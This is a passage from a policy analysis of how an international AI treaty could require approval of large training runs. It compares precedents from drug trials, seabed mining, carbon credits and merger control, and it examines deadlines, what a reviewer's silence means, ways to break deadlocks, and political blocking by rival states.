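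The FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 3* explains that the agency designed the hold procedure for a process that gives reviewers little time. The system is tolerable partly because early trials usually involve a few dozen volunteers, and doctors can stop giving them the drug. A drug on sale may reach millions of people before anyone notices a rare side effect, so the company needs approval before selling it.

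Reviewers can pause a training run, just as they can pause an early drug trial. But the harm from a drug trial falls mostly on participants who consented, while a stolen model could hurt people anywhere. The 30-day rule is therefore a reasonable precedent only for runs whose weights would do limited damage if stolen.

### Seabed mining

Mining the seabed in international waters requires something close to dual-key approval. A company needs a state to sponsor it and the International Seabed Authority to approve its "plan of work". The Authority's expert Legal and Technical Commission reviews the plan and makes a recommendation to a Council of 36 states.

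If the Commission recommends approval, the *Agreement on Part XI* (1994) makes rejection very hard. Two thirds of the Council members present and voting must reject the plan, including a majority in each of the Council's four chambers. Three of these chambers, which represent large consumers of the minerals, the biggest investors in seabed mining and major exporters, have only four members each. If all 36 Council members vote, two members of one of these small chambers can block a rejection that the other 34 support. The plan also counts as approved if the Council makes no decision within 60 days, or within a longer period it has set.

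If the Commission recommends rejection or makes no recommendation, the burden shifts to the plan's supporters. They need two thirds of the votes, and no chamber may have a majority against the plan. If every member votes, any 13 members can block it, and so can three members of a small chamber.

Because so much depended on the recommendation, members argued about who controlled it. Pew Charitable Trusts (2023) noted that one state planned to sponsor an application for commercial mining after July 2023, even though the Authority would not have finished its mining rules. Greenpeace International (2023), which opposes the industry, welcomed many delegations' support for letting the Council tell the Commission to make no recommendation. RIFS (2023), a research institute, argued that the Council could lawfully tell the Commission what kind of recommendation to give. The International Seabed Authority's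 *Co-Facilitators' Briefing Note* (2023) recorded broad agreement on a more modest point, that the Council could still reject a mining plan submitted before the rules were ready. If an AI treaty gives its experts' advice this much weight, it should specify whether the council may instruct them.

The Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts by July 2026, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). The Council does not appear ever to have rejected a plan that the Commission recommended, though it doesn't approve everything at once. JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* reports that a session earlier in 2026 ended with an application from Impossible Metals Bahrain still pending. Commercial mining has not begun under the Authority, which has been working on the rules since 2014. Forty-five countries want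 a moratorium or a precautionary pause, but even if they held most of the Council's seats, they might be unable to reject a recommended mining plan.

A July 2026 decision on an existing contract showed that fixed criteria can leave little room to refuse. Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of The Metals Company, had applied to extend its exploration contract by five years. The Authority was investigating whether the company had met its obligations, after a sister company sought American permits for the same areas. The Commission had recommended the extension, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), and many Council members regarded the investigation as a separate procedure. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the Council granted the extension because the company met the criteria for renewal.

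Fixed criteria protect an applicant from political refusal, but they can also force a council to ignore a serious doubt. Under an AI treaty, credible evidence that the applicant lied in its dossier should suspend the decision until someone has checked the evidence.

### Carbon projects

The Clean Development Mechanism, part of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, gave the international body a lighter role. Projects that cut emissions in developing countries earned credits that richer countries could count towards their own targets. The host state approved each project, and an accredited auditor checked it and asked the Executive Board to register it.

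Under the CDM Executive Board's *Terms of Reference and Procedure for a Registration and Issuance Team*, registration became final after eight weeks, or four for small projects, unless a state involved or at least three Board members requested a review. Those requesting a review had to mark on UNFCCC's *registration request review form* which requirement was in doubt. Three of the Board's ten members could not reject a project on their own, but they could make the whole Board decide on it.

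The Board eventually registered more than 7,800 projects this way, which would have overwhelmed a council voting on every case. But someone still had to notice the bad ones, and the Board set up a team of experts to help its members screen requests. Carbon Market Watch's *Submission to call for input* reports that states hardly ever used their right to request a review, and criticizes the lack of an official way for outsiders to raise concerns at that stage. The states involved had usually approved the project already and had little reason to question it. State A would be in the same position, so an AI treaty should not rely on it to trigger the second review.

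### Which mistake costs more

When neither side has enough votes, affirmative approval risks a false refusal and objection-only review risks a false approval. Let p be the chance that the run is dangerous, H the harm if a dangerous run goes ahead, and D the cost of delaying an acceptable run. Waiting is cheaper on average if

p × H > (1 − p) × D, which means p > D ÷ (H + D).

For the State A firm, 90 idle days cost about $2.2 billion. If a dangerous run would cause $5 billion of harm, waiting is worthwhile only when the chance of danger exceeds about 30%. The threshold falls to about 4% for $50 billion of harm and about 0.2% for $1 trillion.

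State A's regulator rejects some dangerous runs before the council votes. With the illustrative rates used earlier, it permits one dangerous run and 85.5 acceptable ones out of every 100 applications, so about 1.2% of the runs that reach the council are dangerous. At that rate, a run should start despite a tied or inattentive council if the worst plausible harm is $50 billion, but not if it is $1 trillion.

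These figures depend heavily on what counts as a cost of delay. If the model would also bring the public $100 million a day in benefits, D rises to about $11 billion. The break-even chance for $50 billion of harm is then about 18%. For $1 trillion it is about 1.1%, so the choice is almost even. Runs that members disagree on may also be more dangerous than average, because some opponents may have seen a real flaw.

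Scher and colleagues use similar reasoning to set compute thresholds. They argue that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and that setting the limits too high could do enormous harm. They would therefore require approval and monitoring for training runs from 10^22 FLOP and prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is about 1/1,700 of the State A run's compute.

The calculation also assumes that council members respond to evidence. If they vote by allegiance instead, the choice of default only determines which group of six has the power. Under affirmative approval, six rivals of State A that always withhold their votes will stop good runs along with bad ones, while under objection-only review, six allies that always refuse to object will let both through.

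The two designs also differ in who has to make the case. Under affirmative approval, the firm has a reason to submit a complete dossier, because the run can't start until council members are convinced. Under objection-only review, the international staff has to find a flaw in time to object, and it may be too small to do so. If it misses one and the run goes badly, no council member will have signed an approval.

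### Mixed designs

A treaty could let routine runs, such as those from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, start unless the international body objects, and require its approval for larger ones. The State A run, at 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, would then need approval. Some firms would plan runs of 9.9 × 10^26 FLOP to stay below the approval threshold. The treaty could therefore also require approval for smaller runs that use detailed pathogen data, and let any three council members require a full decision on a run, as Board members could with carbon projects. The council members should have to give a specific reason, because otherwise three rivals could delay every run.

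A technical secretariat could make the decision in both groups, and the council would act only to reverse it. If a reversal always takes 10 votes, any six members can protect the secretariat's decision to approve or refuse a run. An abstention then favors the secretariat's decision rather than State A or its opponents. For large runs, an official would also examine the dossier and sign the approval.

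Governments would then compete to choose the head of the secretariat, and powerful states may not want its officials deciding which models they can build. An equal threshold for reversing approvals and refusals also ignores that wrongly allowing a run could do more harm than wrongly blocking one. The council could instead need only a majority to stop a run the secretariat had approved, but two thirds to permit one it had refused.

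The test ban treaty offers a model for decisions after a training run has started. Once 30 council members have approved an inspection, it continues after a progress report unless a majority of the council votes within 72 hours to stop it. Drilling, which is more intrusive, needs a new majority in favour. If the inspectors recommend ending the inspection, it ends unless two thirds of the council disagree.

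For a council of 15, these rules could become:

| Situation | What happens if the council does nothing | Votes needed to change it |
|---|---|---|
| The secretariat has no objection to a routine run | The run starts | 8 to stop it |
| The secretariat objects to a routine run | The run does not start | 10 to permit it |
| The secretariat approves a larger run | The run starts | 8 to stop it |
| The secretariat refuses a larger run | The run does not start | 10 to permit it |
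| The run passes a checkpoint | Training continues | 8 to stop it |
| Inspectors recommend a pause | Training pauses | 10 to let it continue |

A paused run should resume only after a decision to allow it, as a drug trial does after a clinical hold. State A's regulator would keep its own key throughout, and the council could reverse the secretariat only on grounds listed in the treaty.

If the council split 8–4–3 on the State A run, the secretariat's answer would stand. The four opponents would be four votes short of overturning a yes, and the eight supporters would be two votes short of overturning a no. But the table assumes that the secretariat answers every application for a larger run, and a small staff might miss the deadline on a difficult one.

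## Setting deadlines and deciding what silence means

The treaty has to settle whether the State A run may start if the secretariat hasn't answered by its deadline. Under deemed approval, a reviewer's silence counts as permission. That protects a firm from a slow or hostile reviewer, but it could let through a run that nobody outside State A has examined. If silence doesn't count as permission, a reviewer can block a run indefinitely without giving a reason. MIRI has drafted versions of both rules.

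### Two drafts from MIRI

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an international agency with a council of 15 states. A government would report a planned run to the agency in advance, with the training code and an estimate of the compute. If the agency didn't respond within 30 days, the run would count as approved. But the agency could extend the period by giving notice that it needed more time, and the draft sets no limit on these extensions. A government could only appeal against "excessive delays" to the agency's director or the council.

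A single notice therefore cancels the deemed approval. The 30-day rule would still help if the agency had lost the file, because someone has to send the notice, but it would do little against deliberate delay. The draft sets no deadline for the appeal. The council needs two thirds of its 15 members for a quorum, so six could prevent a decision by staying away.

The November 2025 report by Scher and colleagues does not treat silence as approval. Inspectors representing the United States and China, both present at the data centre, must approve a run in writing before it starts. Either may withhold approval or require changes, and the relevant article sets no deadline for them. For an American firm, this comes close to dual-key approval, but a rival government holds the second key instead of an international body. A firm in a third country would need approval from inspectors representing two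 foreign governments.

The November text also provides no way to bypass an inspector who stalls. Its Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus, so a government that had told its inspector to delay could block any attempt to overrule the inspector.

Neither draft would license today's frontier models. Both require approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and ban larger ones, with limited exceptions for purposes such as safety evaluations and medical technology. The State A firm's cluster would pass 10^24 FLOP in less than an hour and a half. At the lower limit, Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so a 30-day review would take four times as long as the run. A treaty drafter could use the drafts' wording on silence, but their time limits apply to much smaller projects.

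The website draft is undated, but it probably came before the November report. Scher's August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, described a treaty run by an international agency, as the website draft does. When Scher and colleagues announced the November report, they called the treaty in that talk an earlier version. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, keeps the approval by both inspectors. The conference version that Scher and colleagues published in July 2026 still requires the coalition's authorities to approve runs in this range. Written approval therefore appears to be MIRI's current position.

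Scher and colleagues gave the United States and China the leading role because the two countries lead in AI and because an agreement is easier to adapt if few governments have to consent to changes. They don't explain in their notes on the training rules why silence stopped counting as approval. The most likely reason is the lack of trust between the two governments, since a government that suspects the other of cheating will want its own inspector's signature. Even so, the November text, like the website draft, lets the technical body grant a "presumption of approval" to particular activities it considers safe. Silence could therefore still help an applicant whose kind of project had already passed a safety review.

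### How other regimes treat silence

| Regime | What needs consent | Time limit | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU merger control | Large mergers | 25 working days for a first review and 90 more for an in-depth one, with extensions | Approval |
| OECD rules on waste | Shipments of certain wastes between members for recycling or other recovery | 30 days | Consent, for up to a year |
| Cartagena Protocol | The first import of a genetically modified organism for release into the environment | 270 days | No consent |

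Companies that want to merge normally may not combine until the European Commission clears the deal. The Commission has a large specialist staff and rarely lets a deadline pass, so treating silence as approval mostly serves to make officials decide on time. If a merger turns out badly, the companies can still sell factories or brands, though at some cost.

The OECD's members are mostly wealthy countries with broadly similar environmental rules, and they treat one another's silence on a proposed waste shipment as consent. The Basel Convention, which covers trade in hazardous waste worldwide, requires the importing state's written consent. If silence counted as consent under the convention, a poor country with two or three officials in its waste office would lose its right to refuse a shipment whenever they were too busy to reply.

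The Cartagena Protocol protects importing countries in the same way. It covers living organisms, which can reproduce after release and may be impossible to recall. Stolen model weights can likewise be copied and may be impossible to recall. The Protocol is therefore a better precedent than merger control for a run whose weights would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Its weakness is that an exporter that has heard nothing by day 271 still has to wait.

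Deemed approval also gives governments an incentive to keep the international body weak. State A could delay its budget contributions or object to new staff, and its firms could then start training runs whenever the assessors missed a deadline. A treaty could accept this risk for routine runs below 10^27 FLOP, because a few council members could still demand a full decision. For the State A run, silence should not count as approval, but the treaty needs another way to get a decision.

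### Starting and stopping the clock

A treaty that sets a deadline also needs to specify when the time begins. The EU's merger clock starts on the working day after the Commission receives a complete notification, so if something is missing, it doesn't start until the company supplies it. Companies often spend months discussing drafts with officials before they file, and none of that time counts towards the 25 working days. Under the OECD rules, the 30 days begin when the importing country's authority acknowledges the notice. The authority is supposed to do this within three working days, but the start still depends on the same authority that has to meet the deadline.

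The timetable proposed for the State A run gives the reviewers 15 days to check the dossier for completeness. Suppose the international body calls it incomplete three times, and the firm takes 10 days to fill the gaps each time. The three rounds take 75 days, and the 90-day review starts only afterwards. The firm waits 165 days, longer than the training run itself, although the reviewer has not officially missed a deadline.

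Three rules would prevent most of this:

- The reviewers may send only one list of gaps. If they notice another gap later, they ask about it during the assessment without restarting the clock.
- If they send no list by day 15, the dossier counts as complete. This is much safer than deemed approval, because the reviewers keep their power to refuse.
- If the firm and a reviewer disagree about whether a document is missing, an independent officer decides within five days.

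Missing evidence should remain a ground for refusal, as it is in the FDA's rules for early drug trials, so that the firm can't benefit from submitting too little evidence. The website draft similarly lets the agency refuse a run if the government doesn't give the agency's staff enough access to the data.

Stopping the clock means suspending a deadline, usually while the applicant answers a question. The European Commission can stop its merger clock when a company fails to answer a formal request for information in time. The Cartagena Protocol doesn't count the days an importing country spends waiting for further information, and it doesn't limit the number of requests. Without a limit, a reviewer can delay a decision indefinitely by asking a trivial question on day 89 of a 90-day review and another as soon as each answer arrives.

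In an AI treaty, either reviewer could stop the clock by sending the firm a written question and stating which ground for refusal the answer would help it assess. The clock would restart the day the firm replied. The stops could add no more than 30 days in total, unless the independent officer found that the firm was withholding evidence. Both reviewers' clocks would have to stop at the same time, because otherwise one would finish its blind opinion weeks before the other.

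The firm can also use up the reviewers' time, such as by sending thousands of pages of new test results on day 70. Drug applications can exceed 100,000 pages, and an AI dossier with full training logs could be longer. If the firm adds major new evidence, the reviewers should get extra days to read it.

### How deadlines affect the quality of decisions

A reviewer working to a deadline may answer less carefully. The best evidence comes from the FDA, which reviewed new drugs without time limits in the two decades before 1992. That year Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees and in return required it to decide 90% of applications on time. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

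Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a drug as having such a problem if it received a "black box" warning, the strongest on an American drug label, or left the market for safety reasons.

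The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, also objected that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, approval near a deadline would be normal and little evidence of haste.

In July, Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said that the FDA's records had missed some too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few classification errors could noticeably change the result. The 88 drugs are also only 28% of the total, which suggests that Throckmorton and Carpenter were counting different things.

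Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, first examining when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. For urgent drugs, which have a six-month deadline, the approval rate in the sixth month was eight times the rate in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of that peak. No such peak existed before 1992. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to 10 in 1997, their peak moved too, which is strong evidence that the deadlines caused the peaks.

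The study then compared the later safety records of 337 drugs. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning, and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with other drugs. Carpenter and colleagues accounted for each drug's novelty and the disease it treated, but the FDA did not assign drugs to deadlines at random. Some of the drugs that took longest may have been harder to assess in ways the data don't capture. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggest that officials under time pressure cut short the final discussions, including those about warnings and labels.

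Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar pattern without formal deadlines. They examined approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators approved 18.64% of the drugs in December, more than double the average for other months, and approvals also rose at month-ends and before national holidays. Drugs approved at these times had more reported adverse effects, although they didn't appear to be more complicated. Cohen and colleagues conclude that officials were trying to finish pending work before the month or year ended or a holiday began. They can't tell whether the extra harm outweighed the benefit to patients who got good drugs sooner. They also cite two studies, one by FDA staff, that question how robust the 2008 result is.

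The studies make it likely that deadlines cause decisions to bunch up and fairly likely that some of the bunched decisions are worse. The effect could be stronger under deemed approval, because an AI reviewer who missed a deadline would have permitted the run. When an FDA reviewer misses one, the agency's fees are at risk, but the drug stays off the market. The AI reviewer might refuse in haste to avoid blame, which the drug studies can't measure because they cover only approved drugs. Carpenter and colleagues note, though, that a rejection just before a deadline sends the work back to the company at much less risk to the agency's reputation.

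A missed deadline can cause the opposite problem. Once a drug review was late, it no longer counted towards the FDA's 90% target, so officials had less reason to hurry. If an AI treaty specifies only that silence is not consent, regulators could give late applications the lowest priority.

Carpenter suggested more flexible deadlines and steadier growth in the FDA's resources, according to the Harvard News Office (2008). Cohen and colleagues propose spreading approvals more evenly through the year, or reviewing some drugs approved in busy periods again before they go on sale. An AI regulator could likewise limit how many reviews end in the same month, and set an earlier checkpoint for any run it approved during a rush.

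### What a delay costs

At $24 million a day, a 30-day delay would cost the State A firm up to $720 million in idle chips. The loss is usually smaller because the firm can use the chips to run its existing models for customers, test parts of the new training code on a small scale, or rent out some capacity. If these uses recovered 60% of the cost, the delay would cost $9.6 million a day, or $288 million for 30 days.

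The firm can plan other uses for its chips only if it knows how long it will wait. Few customers would rent 100,000 chips that the owner might want back at short notice. A fixed decision date is therefore worth money to the firm even if silence doesn't count as approval. But the cost of idle chips doesn't include the sales the firm loses because its new model arrives late, and those losses could be much larger.

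Two reviewers are also more likely to cause a delay than one. If each meets its deadline 80% of the time and their delays are independent, both are on time for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of applications. The firm has to wait for at least one late answer in the other 36%. If difficult applications tend to hold up both reviewers, so that their delays have a correlation of 0.5, both are on time for 72%. For two independent reviewers to both be on time for 90% of applications, each would have to meet its deadline about 95% of the time.

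If each reviewer's silence counted as that reviewer's approval, 4% of runs would start without an answer from either one, assuming their delays were independent. If the delays had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be 12%.

Even if State A's regulator always answered, treating the international body's silence as approval would weaken the second check. In the earlier example, the two reviewers together let through 12% of dangerous runs. If the international body also fails to answer a random 20% of applications, that share rises to 13.6%. The increase is modest, but real silences would not be random. A small staff is most likely to run out of time on unfamiliar or complicated runs, which may also be the most dangerous.

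### Ending a deadlock

Deadlock procedures are for cases where a reviewer doesn't answer, or where both reviewers would accept the run but can't agree on terms. A refusal on grounds listed in the treaty is an answer, even if State A objects to it. If an outsider could turn that refusal into an approval, the run would no longer need both regulators' consent. State A doesn't need a deadlock procedure for its own regulator, since it may refuse a run for its own reasons and can replace officials who are too slow.

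Conditional approval suits cases where the regulators disagree about terms. If the international body worries that someone could copy the weights out of the data centre, it could approve the run on condition that the firm halves the capacity of the outgoing connection. But a reviewer that wants to stall can demand something impossible, or add a new condition whenever the firm meets the last one. The November draft allows this by letting either inspector require changes without limit. Each condition should therefore address a listed ground for refusal and be something an inspector can check. The reviewer should also have to name all its conditions on the same day.

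Staged approval lets training begin but requires another decision at a checkpoint, such as 10^26 FLOP for the State A run. This works well if the reviewers disagree about what the model will be able to do, but a checkpoint comes too late if they disagree about security. Staged approval also gives a stalling reviewer another chance to delay the run, when the firm has already committed all its chips. Training paused at a checkpoint should resume after seven days, at a cost of up to $168 million in idle chips, unless a test has triggered a stopping rule or the body has objected in writing.

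A mediator can help two honest reviewers who have misunderstood each other, for instance because they measured the same risk in different ways. But a mediator has no power over a reviewer who only wants to use up time, and who may welcome more meetings. Mediation should therefore happen in the last 15 days of the review, without extending the deadline. Afterwards, the mediator should record which questions each side refused to answer.

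An expert panel is the strongest remedy because it can decide in the secretariat's place. It must act for the international body, so that the second approval remains international, and it should have the secretariat's power to refuse. A hostile government would try to stop the panel from forming. The United States did something similar at the World Trade Organization by blocking appointments to the Appellate Body, which by December 2019 had too few members to hear new appeals. Members of an AI treaty should agree on a list of perhaps 30 experts before any application arrives, and an official should draw three names by lot. If an expert has a conflict of interest or doesn't turn up, the official draws another. No government would have to consent to the panel in a particular case.

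Default refusal means a run may not start if nobody answers. This is the safest rule when staff are overwhelmed, but it also lets a reviewer block a run by stalling. It should therefore apply only after the panel has had a chance to decide.

For a larger run, the treaty could combine these methods:

1. **Days 76–90:** The reviewers compare their opinions, with a mediator if either asks for one. They may agree on conditions or on approval up to a checkpoint.
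2. **Day 90:** If the secretariat has not decided, the file goes to the panel automatically, with a written list of the open questions.
3. **Days 91–120:** The panel approves the run, approves it with conditions or up to a checkpoint, or refuses it on a listed ground.
4. **Day 120:** If the panel has not decided, the run may not start. The official draws a new panel, which has another 30 days.

With the full 30 days of clock stops, the firm would get the first panel's answer within 150 days of filing. The extra 60 days could cost up to $1.4 billion in idle chips, or $576 million if other uses recovered 60% of that. The automatic transfer would also prevent officials from leaving a request waiting at headquarters, as the UN did in Bosnia. A secretariat whose files often went to the panel would have to explain why to the council that funds it.

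These rules can force an answer but can't ensure that it is fair. A council majority that wanted to stop State A's firm could wait for the secretariat or the panel to approve the run, then vote it down before the deadline, citing one of the grounds in the treaty.

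## How rival states could use the international key to block a competitor

A government can want to stop a foreign training run even if it has no doubts about the run's safety. Suppose State B's best firm is six months behind State A's. If the international body delays the State A run by three months while State B's firm keeps training, the gap shrinks by half. Voting for the delay costs State B almost nothing, while catching up that fast would otherwise take billions of dollars' worth of chips.

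If a refusal takes eight votes out of 15, State B couldn't block a training run in State A alone, but it might find seven allies or offer other states something in return for their votes. The main reason for State B to hold back is that its own firms will also apply for approval, and State A can then find eight votes against them.

### When the threat of retaliation works

A repeated game shows how far the threat of retaliation can deter political blocking. It assumes that each state can get the other's runs refused, and that once either does so for political reasons, both block each other permanently. A state gains g by blocking one rival run and loses c when the rival blocks one of its own. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a government gives to next year's results compared with this year's.

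If each state files one application a year, a state that starts blocking gains g now. From next year it still gains g but also loses c. It does better by holding back if

g + δ(g − c) ÷ (1 − δ) ≤ 0, which simplifies to δ ≥ g ÷ c.

Suppose that g is $1 billion and c is $2.2 billion, the cost of 90 idle days. Both states then hold back from blocking each other if δ is at least 0.45. A government with a δ of 0.9 that blocked its rival would gain $1 billion at once but lose $1.2 billion in every later year. It would value those later losses at $10.8 billion today.

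Restraint is harder to maintain when one state files many more applications than the other. If State A files nA applications a year and State B files nB, State B holds back only if δ ≥ (nA × g) ÷ (nB × c).

| Situation | δ at which State B holds back | Result if δ is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Each state files one application a year | 0.45 | State B holds back |
| State A files ten and State B files two | 2.27, which is impossible | State B blocks |
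| Each files one, but a single block wins State B a lasting lead worth $15 billion | 0.93 | State B blocks |

The five-to-one ratio in the table is realistic, since the United States has five times China's share of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, according to UN panel figures that Tanner and colleagues cite. With a δ of 0.9, State B would start blocking once State A filed about twice as many applications as State B. The result could change if State B's few runs mattered much more to it. For example, State B would not block even at five to one if losing a run cost it $12 billion.

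The lasting lead is the more worrying case, because many people in both governments think that whoever builds the most capable AI first will stay ahead. With a δ of 0.9, State B does not block the training run if the lead is worth less than $9.8 billion. If it also sees a 30% chance each year that the treaty will collapse, its effective δ falls to 0.63, and it will block over a lead worth just over $1 billion.

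State A could also retaliate outside the treaty, for instance by withholding chips. That would give State B more reason not to block applications, but it would also tie every disputed application to the two countries' trade quarrels.

The model assumes that each state can recognise a political refusal, which is often impossible. If the body, in good faith, wrongly refuses one in ten acceptable runs, and State A treats every refusal as an attack, the chance that restraint lasts through ten such applications is 0.9^10, or about 35%. State A could avoid this by tolerating some refusals, but State B could then occasionally block a run for political reasons and blame the evidence.

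If the two states refused all of each other's runs, frontier training would effectively pause, which some people would welcome. The pause probably wouldn't last, because a state that could never get a run approved would have little reason to stay in the treaty.

### Mergers that one authority did not approve

Merger control provides the best evidence of how rival governments use such a power. Large companies often need approval from several countries before they can merge, so one regulator can block a deal that all the others accept.

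| Deal | Who approved | Who did not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric and Honeywell, about $42 billion | United States, with conditions (May 2001) | European Commission (3 July 2001) | The deal collapsed |
| Qualcomm and NXP, about $44 billion | Eight authorities, including the United States and the EU | China, which had not decided by 25 July 2018 | Qualcomm paid NXP $2 billion |
| Intel and Tower, $5.4 billion | Other authorities raised no known obstacle | China, which had not decided by 15 August 2023 | Intel paid Tower $353 million |
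| Synopsys and Ansys, $35 billion | Every other authority concerned, including the United States, the EU and Britain | Nobody; China approved last, on 14 July 2025 | The companies accepted extra conditions |
| Meta and Manus, about $2 billion | No foreign approval is known to have played a part | China (27 April 2026) | Meta had to undo the purchase |

#### General Electric and Honeywell

The European Commission feared that General Electric would sell its jet engines together with Honeywell's aircraft electronics, and that its leasing business would favour aircraft that used both. American politicians accused the Commission of protecting European industry. But American rivals such as United Technologies had also lobbied against the deal, and the Commission gave detailed reasons that a court could check. In December 2005 the EU's Court of First Instance rejected the argument about bundled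 sales but upheld the ban on the merger, because the two companies competed directly in a few markets, such as engines for large regional jets.

One case isn't enough to tell whether the European Commission is biased. In *Is E.U. Merger Control Used for Protectionism?*, Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick (2018) examined more than 5,000 mergers reported to the Commission between 1990 and 2014 and found no systematic bias against foreign buyers. The American and European authorities most likely disagreed in good faith about GE.

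#### Qualcomm and NXP

Evidence of a political motive is much stronger for Qualcomm, an American chip designer that agreed in October 2016 to buy the Dutch chipmaker NXP. By spring 2018, eight of the nine authorities reviewing the deal had approved it, leaving only China. The United States and China were then threatening each other with tariffs, and American sanctions were crippling the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. On 13 May, President Trump tweeted that ZTE would get relief. About 12 hours later, Bloomberg reported that China would speed up its review of Qualcomm, according to Nextgov's *Qualcomm and Other Pawns of the U.S.-China Tech Spat See Hope* (2018).

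The review ran into difficulty again after new American tariff threats in July, and the companies' deadline passed without a decision. China's regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), said that Qualcomm's proposals had not yet resolved its competition concerns and that it regretted the companies' decision to abandon the deal. The law firm McDermott accepts in *Merger Control in China Following the Termination of Qualcomm/NXP* that there were real competition issues, on which the EU had also imposed conditions, but notes that they had seemed solvable until the tariff dispute grew worse.

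The most telling evidence came in December, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce in the trade war. The White House then announced that Xi was "open to approving" the deal if Qualcomm presented it again, as Meyer reported in *U.S. and China Talk Up Qualcomm-NXP Merger. There’s Just One Problem* (2018). A truce on tariffs could not have changed competition in the chip market. However, only the American side reported the offer, and Chinese regulators denied any link to the trade war. By then, Qualcomm considered the matter closed.

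#### Intel and Tower

Intel's attempt to buy Tower, an Israeli chip manufacturer, failed without China even stating any concerns. The companies signed their agreement in February 2022 and extended the deadline to wait for China's approval. Intel's chief executive, Patrick Gelsinger, travelled there in July 2023 to ask for it. A month later the companies abandoned the deal because they had received "no indications" about approval, according to Tower Semiconductor's *Tower Announces Termination of Intel Acquisition Agreement* (2023).

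The Associated Press article *Intel is backing off a $5.4 billion deal* (2023) linked the delay to American limits on China's access to advanced chips. The timing supports this, but China's regulator gave no reasons that could be checked against the evidence. Its silence stopped the deal and made the motive almost impossible to prove.

#### Synopsys and Ansys

Synopsys makes software for designing chips, and Ansys makes software for simulating how products behave. Their deal was too small to require notifying China, but SAMR required a filing in May 2024 anyway, according to MLex's *Synopsys-Ansys deal wins China approval after close scrutiny* (2025). On 29 May 2025, the US government barred Synopsys from selling certain products to China. Wang reported in *China delays Synopsys–Ansys deal amid heightened US tech export curbs* that Chinese regulators then delayed approval. The United States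 lifted the restrictions on 2 July, as Synopsys (2025) announced, and China approved the deal 12 days later.

China had real competition concerns. The American regulator, the FTC, also found that the merger would reduce competition in three markets, for optical software, photonic software and tools that analyse a chip's power use. Both countries made the companies sell businesses in these areas. Two days before the American restrictions ended, the companies had also said the Chinese review was at an advanced stage, so it might have finished in July even if the restrictions had stayed in place.

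China's other conditions are harder to explain by competition concerns alone. Reuters' *China gives conditional nod to Synopsys-Ansys deal, removing last major hurdle* (2025) reports that the merged company must keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms and renew certain agreements when those customers ask. Some of these duties last ten years. Merger conditions often protect customers in this way, but these would also help China if the United States restricted exports again. Skadden's *China Is Clearing More Global Deals* (2025) notes that China approved two deals that year within days of an easing in trade tensions with the United States.

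#### Meta and Manus

The Manus case is the closest to AI regulation. A Chinese team founded Manus, which makes AI agents. The company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta bought it in December. On 27 April 2026, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw. According to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026), the agency's one-line statement did not name Meta and gave no reasons.

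The agency used a security review, which it may open even if nobody has notified it of the deal. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) reports that this was the first completed deal China had ordered companies to undo under its 2021 security rules. Chinese officials had reportedly considered merger control too, but that would have required more explanation, because SAMR would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasons.

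Rivalry was probably one of several motives. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026), writing from a Beijing law firm, infers that officials worried about the export of controlled technology, the transfer of Chinese data and an apparent attempt to escape Chinese rules by moving to Singapore. But Zhou considers the most important reason to be that selling Manus to a large American company could weaken China's competitive position in AI. American officials also restrict deals with China on security grounds, and neither country separates security from technological leadership very clearly in its reviews.

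The order worked. By June, Manus's early investors were planning to buy it back from Meta for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In September, Manus was independent again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

#### How typical these cases are

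Famous failures give an exaggerated picture of Chinese merger control. *China Merger Control* (Monaghan, Ren and Wang, 2025) calls worries about it "often overstated". Many decisions contain ordinary competition analysis. Emch (2026) describes one about air cargo between China and Japan, in which SAMR found that newcomers couldn't get landing slots in Tokyo and ordered the merged company to give some up. McDermott thought Qualcomm was probably an outlier and political risk was concentrated in large deals by American companies in sensitive industries.

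The outliers are a better guide to frontier training runs than the average merger is, because nearly all such runs would be large projects in the most sensitive industry. The average offers some reassurance to companies in less sensitive industries, such as those that make cargo planes or cough medicine.

### Why companies obeyed a foreign refusal

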